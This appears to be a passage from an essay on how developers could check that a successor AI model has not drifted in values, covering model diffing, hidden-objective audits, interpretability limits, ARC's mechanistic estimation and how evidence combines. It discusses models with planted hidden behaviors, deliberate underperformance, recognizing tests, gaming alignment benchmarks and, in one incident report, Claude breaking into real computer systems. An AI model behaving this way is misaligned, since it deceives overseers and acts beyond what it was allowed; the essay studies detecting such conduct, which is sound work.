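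Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the crosscoder's feature list for features that only one model has. They compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, from the American company Meta, on 100 million pairs of activations. Without directing the crosscoder to look for political features, they found one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive subjects on and off.

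A standard crosscoder, without reserved features, found only a single broad version of the Party feature. Its training favors features that help describe both models, so it learns shared features first. In an artificial example where the researchers knew all 2,048 concepts in advance, standard crosscoders learned the 102 unshared concepts late and missed more of them. This bias is a problem for a developer who wants to rule out drift, because a crosscoder gives the same result when it misses a difference as when there is none.

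Reserving features reduces this bias but causes more false alarms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested for both kinds of error. Its method, which also favors differences, found features that caused the trained behavior in all ten test models, while competing methods did so in four to six. When the two models did not differ meaningfully, the method did not produce a signal like the one it gave for real differences.

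Companies have begun to compare the internals of their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognize tests during training.

### Audits with something to find

In most of these experiments, someone had planted a difference and the auditors knew it existed. The same was true of the best-known audits of hidden objectives, by Marks and colleagues and then Sheshadri and colleagues in 2025. Kocher and colleagues write that teams in these audits had to uncover 52 hidden biases in a reward model, which scores answers during training. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

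Another audit in 2025 was closer to the developer's problem because some of the models were harmless. Taylor and colleagues gave auditors two models that deliberately did badly on certain tasks and three harmless ones, and asked them to work out which were which. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, while calling all five harmless would have gotten three right.

### The problem of induction inside the network

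Suppose a developer finds that both models refuse to deceive because of the same "honesty" feature. It is tempting to conclude that they will also be honest in situations no test covered, but there is an objection:

1. The conclusion depends on what the feature means in those situations.
2. Researchers infer a feature's meaning from the inputs on which they have seen it active.
3. Those inputs are a finite sample.
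4. Several meanings can fit the sample and differ elsewhere. A feature for honesty and one for *C*-honesty would look the same if condition *C* never held.
5. So the developer is again inferring the unseen from the seen, with features instead of answers.

Arvan's argument against safety testing also covered evidence from inside a network, for much the same reason. The problem also arises in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, both for John the Gospel writer and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of what activates the neuron, the kind much past work relied on, doesn't mention John. The paper also cites earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*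 (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar concern about the choice of prompts, which matters because researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behavior in new situations.

One reply is that researchers can intervene on the model's internals. A probe might pick up something that merely accompanies deception, but steering shows whether a direction causes it. Earlier work found that simple probes could detect when a model with a hidden behavior was about to show it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used a direction from such a probe to try to switch off the hidden behaviors of 16 models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a developer who knew the trigger could have tested the model on it directly.

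Researchers also learn the effects of an intervention only on the inputs they test. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The experiment covered every neuron but only one prompt, and according to the library's notes, a neuron may act differently on other prompts.

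A second reply is that networks reuse their parts. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the activations. The developer can read that list from the weights, and it is the same in every situation, including those nobody anticipated. Shone and Dunlap found that the list's meaning also stays roughly the same across most layers. The developer still has to infer when the neuron will be active and how the rest of the network will respond.

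Further training also seems to reuse a model's existing parts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in several retrained models with the same neuron in the original. They found that retraining drew on functions the neurons had from pre-training, and that comparing neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. A developer who has studied a neuron in the predecessor may therefore know much about what it does in a lightly retrained successor.

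The same study tested methods of "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A model with hidden knowledge could give the same wrong answers on a test as a model that has lost it, so comparing internals can reveal an important difference that the answers don't show.

Finally, a short description of a neuron narrows down what the neuron might do more than a record of its activity does, and researchers can test the description on new inputs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also made it possible to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in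 a collection of 10 billion tokens.

That last result is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because the descriptions held for inputs well beyond those already seen. But it shows only that the described inputs activate the neuron, and other inputs may activate it too. Tigges and colleagues report a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, which a smaller sample could easily have missed.

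It seems easier to generalize from past observations about a network's parts than about its answers, because a situation nobody anticipated will probably activate many neurons that researchers have seen activate in thousands of unrelated texts. But the situation is new because it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way, and understanding each neuron separately isn't enough to predict what a new combination of them will do.

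### How much of a network people can read

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread individual neurons, which most had until recently thought were too tangled to study. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Cammarata instead counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

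In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the change to better tools and newer models. He calls the new view a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on where the thresholds are set.

The evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion but comes from a different measurement. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that rarely does this could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

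Even if every neuron were readable, a developer would have to read a great many of them. Tigges and colleagues report that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in most of their model with only a 2.9% increase in its prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The 2.9% is an average over sampled text, so neurons that hardly matter there could still be essential in a rare situation.

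Some behaviors involve far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a grammar task. Small circuits are easier to understand but also easier to overlook. If 3% of the poles in Qwen3-8B were unexplained, those roughly 26,500 poles would be enough for more than 200 circuits of that size.

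Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model works internally, and that may not change soon. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down completely into parts it could understand. Over the past year, the team has turned towards work that can help with safety sooner, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of past bad behavior.

### When the comparison finds nothing

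Two models with different weights always differ internally, so a developer who reports no internal difference can only mean that none of the differences they found and understood seemed to concern values. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the comparison was to find a hidden difference in values if one existed.

In the Bayesian example, 10,000 matching answers left the odds at 5 to 1 that the models were the same rather than different in some hidden way. Suppose an internal comparison detects a share *s* of hidden differences and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *s*). If *s* were 11/12, as in the tests with whales and other planted behaviors, the odds would rise to 60 to 1. If *s* were a third, the share of planted biases that Kocher and colleagues found, the odds would rise to only 7.5 to 1. An internal comparison can raise the odds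 when more prompts of the same kind cannot, because a hidden difference must be present in the weights even when nothing activates it.

But nobody knows *s* for a real successor. The 11 out of 12 result came from a small model with planted behaviors, and the researchers knew which words to look for. If real drift comes from broad training, its traces may be as faint as those in the diluted models of Minder and colleagues. Comparing activations can also miss a feature that the chosen text never activates, just as a set of prompts can miss a behavior that none of them triggers.

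A developer could estimate *s* by having one team use broad and varied training to plant hidden changes in some copies of the successor and leave other copies alone. A second team would search all the copies without knowing which ones had been changed. This would measure false alarms as well as misses. However, the estimate would probably be too high for unplanned drift, because the first team could plant only changes that somebody had thought of.

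## Calculating behavior from the weights instead of sampling it

A search for differences between two networks may miss one. A proof covering everything a network can do would remove that risk, and engineers already have proofs of this kind for some computer hardware.

### A circuit that nobody can test completely

A 64-bit division circuit divides one whole number of up to 64 binary digits by another, so it has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million copies of the circuit, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need about 10¹⁶ years to test them all.

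An engineer can still show that a design gives the right quotient for every pair in which the divisor isn't zero. The simplest designs work like long division by hand. The circuit reads the dividend one binary digit at a time and keeps a running quotient *Q* and a running remainder *R*. Let *A* be the part of the dividend it has read so far, and *B* the divisor. The proof is then:

1. At the start, *A*, *Q* and *R* are all 0, so *A* = *QB* + *R*, and *R* is less than *B*.
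2. Suppose both facts hold before some step. Reading the next digit, *d*, turns *A* into 2*A* + *d*. The circuit turns *Q* into 2*Q* and *R* into 2*R* + *d*, so the equation still holds.
3. The old remainder was at most *B* − 1, so the new one is at most 2*B* − 1. If it is *B* or more, the circuit subtracts *B* from it and adds 1 to *Q*. The equation still holds, and the remainder is again less than *B*.
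4. So both facts hold after every step, including the 64th, when *A* is the whole dividend and *Q* is the correct quotient.

These steps don't depend on any particular numbers, so they cover pairs nobody has thought of, and they don't assume that untested pairs resemble tested ones. Hume allowed that abstract reasoning can prove a claim if denying it would be a contradiction, and it would be a contradiction for a circuit to follow this design and return a wrong quotient. A physical chip can still overheat, and we can learn how often only from experience.

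Faster designs are more complicated and leave more room for mistakes. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor learned that its division circuit sometimes gave wrong answers because a table lacked five entries. Intel estimated that the error affected one in nine billion random divisions. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take about 27 billion error-free random tests. The recall cost Intel about $475 million, and the company turned to formal verification, mathematically proving that a design meets a written specification.

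Formal verification needs a specification and a structure simple enough to prove things about. The division circuit's specification is that *A* = *QB* + *R* with *R* less than *B*, and its structure is one step repeated 64 times. Nobody has written a comparable specification of honesty, and a language model's weights come from training, not from a design that repeats one simple step. Agarwal's trilemma also implies that no fast procedure can be both sound and complete for every network.

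When one model replaces another, the old model could serve as part of the specification. Chip designers do something similar when they prove that a faster circuit computes the same function as the original. But developers want the new model to answer differently in many cases, so they would still have to specify which differences count as drift.

### A rule against extrapolating

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants algorithms that calculate from a network's weights roughly how often the network will do a certain thing. It calls the results mechanistic estimates, and they would be something between a proof and a test. The algorithm may rely on an explanation as large and unreadable as the network, so this work doesn't depend on finding features that people can understand.

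The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule also applies inside the network, so if two neurons were active together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they are active together on other inputs.

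The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the rule with a network that takes *n* binary digits as input. A rough analysis of the weights suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the outputs for only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and give no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the rest. If *n* is 20, that is about 0.0001.

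If the network does always output 1, this estimate is badly wrong. The Center believes that there must then be a short explanation of why, and that the estimator may return 1 only once it has that explanation. By the same rule, a developer who got matching answers from two models on 10,000 prompts would learn only about those prompts.

In place of extrapolation, the Center mostly uses a presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until an analysis shows a connection. Suppose that a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model, the detector and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, while measuring the three conditions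 separately takes about three million.

A presumption of independence can be false, unlike the steps in the division proof. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. The Center relies on what mathematicians call the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if the result of a calculation differs greatly from what such presumptions predict, there is a reason that someone could find.

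Number theory offers some support. *A Mike's-Eye View* considers whether a whole number has an even or an odd number of prime factors, which looks as random as a coin flip. If it were random, the counts of "even" and "odd" numbers up to *N* would typically differ by about √*N*. Mathematicians have proved that the two kinds are equally common in the long run, as randomness would predict. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that the difference grows hardly any faster than √*N*. But AI models, unlike whole numbers, can be trained to look harmless, so this support may not carry over to them.

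### The matching sampling principle

The Center's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that, given the weights and a suitable explanation not much longer than the weights, is at least as accurate as sampling with a similar amount of computation.

In symbols, let *M*θ(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with weights *θ*, where *c* is a context and *x* a random input. Let *π* be the explanation and *G* the estimator, and let 1/*ε*² be the number of samples that the estimator has to match. For every architecture there is a *G*, and for every *θ* there is a *π*, such that for every *ε* the estimator takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/*ε*² times, and:

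E_c[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − E_x[*M*θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² × E_c[Var_x(*M*θ(*c*, *x*))]

The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the same quantity for sampling, since averaging *N* samples divides the variance by *N*. If a network outputs 0 and 1 equally often and *ε* is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs and is typically off by half a percentage point.

Without the context, the explanation could just be the right answer, and the estimator could copy it. A short explanation can't list the answers for a huge number of possible contexts, so it has to describe how the network works.

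Suppose a circuit has 100 binary inputs and an average output of 0.49, although a rough analysis suggests 0.5. Detecting the discrepancy by sampling takes about 10,000 samples. But if only the first ten inputs affect the output, an estimator given that fact as an explanation can check all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact average over all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

The principle is only that an estimator can match sampling, because some networks have no structure, and there is no shortcut for adding up the many accidents that produce their behavior. The Alignment Research Center expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This is a hope, and the principle itself remains unproved.

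### Carrying statistics through the layers

The Center's most developed method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates a description of each layer's activations in turn, without running the network. Suppose two independent inputs each follow the standard bell curve, and a neuron receives three times one input plus four times the other. This sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Many networks then replace negative values with 0, an operation called ReLU. For a bell curve centered on 0, the mean after ReLU is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

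Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Each condition is met a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 1/16 probability that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because *x*₂ appears in both conditions. An accurate method therefore has to track relationships as well as averages. A method called cumulant propagation does this using cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

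Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied the method to simple, untrained networks with random weights. They proved that for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently wide layers, it reaches a given accuracy about *n* times faster than sampling, where *n* is the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU and 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

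The method's advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events that occur about once in 570,000 inputs with a typical relative error below 30%. That many samples would include such an event only about 1% of the time, and would otherwise give an estimate of zero. The relative error matters because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, guessing zero gives a very small absolute error when an event is rare enough.

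A network with random weights has no values that could drift. Training strengthens particular relationships among neurons, including some that this method ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The division proof also had a base case, in which every number was 0, but proving the step from one digit to the next took most of the work. The missing step here would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

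### Rare outputs in small language models

For trained models, the evidence comes from much cruder methods. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests such methods on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be a model's first choice for the next token, given one of eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

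One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare token likely, draws them more often than they would normally occur, and counts each one less to compensate. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as normal counts a thousandth as much. Another approach, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the model's final step instead of searching for inputs. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part of each record with the second part of every other. This turns 65,000 records into more than four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real input did.

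Both approaches beat plain sampling. The two versions of importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the model's scores, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

This ranking was disappointing for the Center's program. Importance sampling works only if a search can find an input that triggers the behavior, and a dangerous model's trigger may be impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. We can estimate how often a chosen hash occurs by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. Quadratic logit decomposition doesn't need a trigger, but it uses samples to estimate how activations vary, so it doesn't strictly follow the Center's rule.

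*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both approaches and in how the earlier study had scored them. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for this with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

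Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, it might use nine stages, each reached by a tenth of the cases that reached the one before. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate, an error that a developer worried about a catastrophe might prefer.

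### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a short list. Checking every possible list would prove a model's accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of how the models work to write proofs that needed less computation. More faithful explanations of a model gave tighter bounds.

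The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call compounding structureless errors. Every explanation leaves out small details, and a proof has to allow for the largest combined error those omissions could cause. For example, if an explanation leaves 1,000 errors of up to 0.01 each, a proof must allow for a total error of 10. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, their total would typically be about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggested settling for guarantees about the typical case, which is close to what the Center does when it presumes independence.

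Since then, researchers have used compact proofs mainly to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this purpose and cites two follow-up studies. An explanation scores well if it leads to a tight bound and a short proof. A developer could use this method to check a claim about why the successor refuses to help with theft, but only if the network is small enough for such a proof.

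### From small networks to frontier models

Nobody can make a useful estimate of this kind for a frontier model. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that we can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated math problems but can't predict that rate from how the model works. He thinks it very likely that every such regularity has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanations will be roughly as easy as training the networks. He puts the Center's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the program fails, he says, that may well be clear within 6 to 12 months.

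*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the Center, is more pessimistic. It considers the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, would write at least 100 words ending in a particular threat. A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that the researcher doubts anyone could reliably estimate their total probability.

A complete copy of the weights may not be enough to calculate a network's behavior without sampling it. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody who reads it can efficiently learn more than its inputs and outputs would reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, reading them would be no better than sampling. Nobody has shown that ordinary training does this, but the Alignment Research Center takes the possibility as a reason to watch a network's training and record each piece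 of structure as it forms. Building an explanation of the network this way might take as much computation as the training itself, which the Center would accept.

This requirement causes a problem when a developer replaces a model. If the developer trained the predecessor without building an explanation, there may be no way to add one afterwards. Repeating the training wouldn't help much, because Chang and colleagues got a noticeably different network when they repeated a run, even with the same seed. The developer might then have an estimate for the successor but nothing to compare it with.

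Presumptions of independence can also fail inside a network. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on the input and the answer. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true average is 1. But an estimator that works one layer at a time and can't analyze the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates the average as 0.5.

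The same mistake could make a successor look safer than it is. Suppose the successor has two internal safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 conversations, and both work only when the model thinks it is being tested. An estimator that treated the failures as independent would estimate that both safeguards fail together once in a million conversations, when they actually do so once in 1,000.

No efficient method is likely to avoid all such mistakes, since accurate estimation is NP-hard in general. The Center replies that an estimate only has to be good enough to catch a model that would deliberately cause harm. Training had to build that tendency into the weights, so an estimator that incorporates everything training "knew" should detect it. *Low Probability Estimation* objects that this standard is unclear, even to someone who spent a year at the Center trying to understand it.

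### Who supplies the inputs and the bad outcomes

The Center's program tries to estimate the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 when *x* comes from *D*, where *M* is the model, *C* is a detector that returns 1 for a bad output, and *D* is a distribution of inputs. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to that detector and that distribution. The proof about division needed no distribution, because it covered every pair, and its specification was one line of algebra. For a language model, someone has to choose *D* and build *C*, and it isn't obvious how to do either for a situation that nobody has anticipated.

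*Estimating Tail Risk* proposes using a weaker but trusted AI as the detector. It would have more time to think than the model it checks, and it could question that model and run experiments. Because it doesn't need a list of bad outcomes, it could flag a kind of bad action that nobody had foreseen. But the detector is also a neural network, and it wouldn't have been tested in that situation either. To trust its judgments, the developer would need the same kind of evidence about the detector that they lack about the successor.

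If the detector recognizes even a small share of harmful actions, a model that sometimes plans harm will get a higher estimate than one that never does. But if the detector can't recognize some kind of harm at all, a model that does only that kind will look as safe as a harmless one. The Center hopes eventually to notice when an output looks good for an unusual reason. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the program.

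A developer could look for drift by using the detector to check both models' outputs for differences in the models' aims. The developer wouldn't need a complete account of good conduct, but the detector would still have to separate changes in aims from changes in ability.

The natural choice for the inputs is a distribution fitted to real conversations. The Alignment Research Center accepts sampling for this purpose, since reasoning about weights can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework. It argues that nothing has shaped the world to fool testers in the way that training may have shaped the model.

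An estimator can still be wrong about the inputs a model will receive, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Low Probability Estimation* describes a hypothetical model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹² that a prompt has all three. But people who write unkind things may also tend to write untrue ones, and the model's weights need not contain any information about that tendency. The probability of a new kind of situation is even harder to estimate, because it appears in none of the recorded conversations, and a distribution fitted to them may give it almost no probability.

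### Searching over distributions

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in use. An estimate from the weights would then have an advantage over sampling, which would almost certainly miss a situation that turns up once in 10¹⁵ inputs. Suppose that no input is more than a billion times as common in use as in the wide distribution. If a calculation showed that drift occurs on at most one in 10¹⁵ inputs from the wide distribution, it could occur on at most one in a million inputs in use, and nobody would need to anticipate the situations in which it might occur.

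But someone would have to verify the factor of a billion. A distribution that picks every token at random includes every possible prompt, but Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so any particular 100-token prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸. To rule out drift on that prompt, the calculated rate would have to be even lower. Almost all the other prompts would be gibberish, and a harmless model might occasionally answer gibberish with something that sets off the detector. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

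*Competing with sampling* proposes letting an automated search choose the distribution *D*. The search adjusts *D* to raise the estimated rate of catastrophes, while training adjusts the model to lower it. This resembles adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them, but here the search doesn't have to find a failure. For example, it might find that the estimate rises when conversations mention that the operator has lost access to its servers, even though every such conversation anyone has tried ended well. A developer comparing two models could search in the same way for the distribution with the most estimated drift.

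*Low Probability Estimation* raises several objections. It is hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every example is realistic, and even harder to guess that a model would misbehave somewhere in it without being able to identify a single case. Training against an imperfect estimate may also teach the model to lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

The essay's hardest case is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, one of Carlsmith's examples of an input that nobody can produce yet. A distribution that guesses the factors at random would include the right ones less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, and such a small probability would hardly affect training. The Alignment Research Center recognizes this problem and says that the search must allow distributions that nobody can sample from. The phrase "the prime factors of RSA-2048" describes exactly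 one input, even though nobody can write that input down. An estimator that reasons from descriptions might use the phrase, but according to *Low Probability Estimation*, nobody has proposed a way to do this.

*Estimating Tail Risk* adds that the estimate should include whatever the model has learned about the inputs it will receive. If the model is waiting for an event that its testers haven't thought of, the weights may reveal what that event is. This wouldn't help with a situation that neither the testers nor the model anticipated. For example, a successor might have no plan for a new tool, a change in the law and an odd request occurring together, and still act differently from its predecessor when they first do.

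A search could reach that situation if its distributions were built from parts. A developer who listed 1,000 tools, 1,000 legal changes and 1,000 requests would write 3,000 entries and cover a billion combinations, most of which nobody had ever considered. Anticipating parts is much easier than anticipating whole situations, but the search would still leave out any situation that involved an unlisted part. Another language model could help extend the lists, though if its training resembled the successor's, it might leave out the same things.

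## How different kinds of evidence combine

A developer who has compared the two models' outputs, training and internals still has to combine the results into one judgment. In the Bayesian example, after 10,000 matching answers, the odds were 5 to 1 that the models were the same rather than different in some hidden way. Suppose the developer then compares the models' internals with a method that detects 80% of hidden differences and never raises a false alarm, and the method finds no difference. This result is five times as likely if the models are the same, so the odds rise to 25 to 1, and the probability of a hidden difference falls from 16.7% to 3.8%.

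Suppose the developer also has an AI agent spend a week trying to provoke the successor into acting differently from its predecessor. This search would also find 80% of hidden differences, and it finds nothing. Multiplying by five again gives odds of 125 to 1 against a hidden difference, or a 0.8% probability that one exists. But multiplying is correct only if the agent is as likely to find a difference that the internal comparison missed as it is to find any other.

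### Results that share an assumption

The developer might have compared activations on the same collection of conversations that the agent varied to look for trouble. Both methods would then depend on a hidden difference leaving some sign in conversations of roughly that kind.

Suppose that if there is a hidden difference, this assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that neither method can find the difference when it is false. When it is true, each method misses one difference in nine, independently of the other. Each method alone still misses 20% of differences (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9), as before. But the chance that both miss is about 11% (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/81) instead of 4%. Two clean results are therefore nine times as likely if the models are the same as if they differ, so the odds that the models are the same rise to 45 to 1 instead of 125 to 1.

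Further methods that rely on the same assumption add almost nothing:

| Clean results | Odds if the methods are independent | Odds if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 2 | 125 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 3 | 625 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| 5 | 15,625 to 1 | just under 50 to 1 |

No number of such methods can raise the odds above 50:1, because they all fail together 10% of the time. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as a direct comparison of the weights, which doesn't require running either model on any conversation. If a weight comparison also missed 20% of hidden differences, but for unrelated reasons, one clean result would raise the odds from 45:1 to 225:1.

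To find a shared assumption, the developer can suppose that there is a hidden difference and ask how each result could still have come out clean. If the same explanation works for several results, they all depend on the assumption that it is false. For example, if the successor recognizes tests, that could explain both its good answers and its normal-looking activations during those tests. If nobody thought of condition *C*, that could explain clean results from the prompts, a hundred sister models and a probe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the possibility that training has taught models to game the benchmarks companies use to measure alignment, which would explain good scores on all of those benchmarks.

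The developer can also measure how much the two methods' misses overlap by planting hidden changes in 100 copies of the successor and running both methods on each. If each method misses 20 copies and the misses are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have about 11 in common, the methods probably share a weakness.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a real argument of this form. The company concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning that it affects their behavior generally. It gives four supporting arguments:

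- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad models suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular processes that trained these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment, which examined the models themselves.

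The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it, so it matters how independent those claims are. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment assessment is weaker evidence, and so is the experience with earlier models to the extent that it came from similar assessments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already raised this worry about the alignment assessment in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

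### A friend who has never had the chance

Carlsmith writes that he can be quite confident his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. His confidence probably rests on what he knows about people in general, on Bob's record, and on Bob's motives. A developer has similar but weaker evidence of each kind about a successor model.

Bob is human, and people very rarely kill their friends. Even if Bob has never stood behind Carlsmith at the edge of a cliff, a great many other people have stood behind a friend at one, so the evidence about human nature includes the dangerous situation. The closest counterpart for a successor model is shared training, since models with the same base refuse harmful requests in much the same way. But few if any earlier models have had a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and turned it down, so the developer has no large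 set of similar cases to consult.

Bob's record also covers many years, including times when he had no reason to think anyone was watching. A successor's record is much shorter, though the developer can keep and search all of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that searching a record can miss incidents. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and reported three in July. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, Claude reviewed them, and the search found nothing else as serious.

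This search was more thorough than any search of a friend's life could be, but it used Claude to judge Claude's conduct. If the models share a blind spot, the record and the review could contain the same error. The predecessor's record is also evidence about the successor only to the extent that their training was similar.

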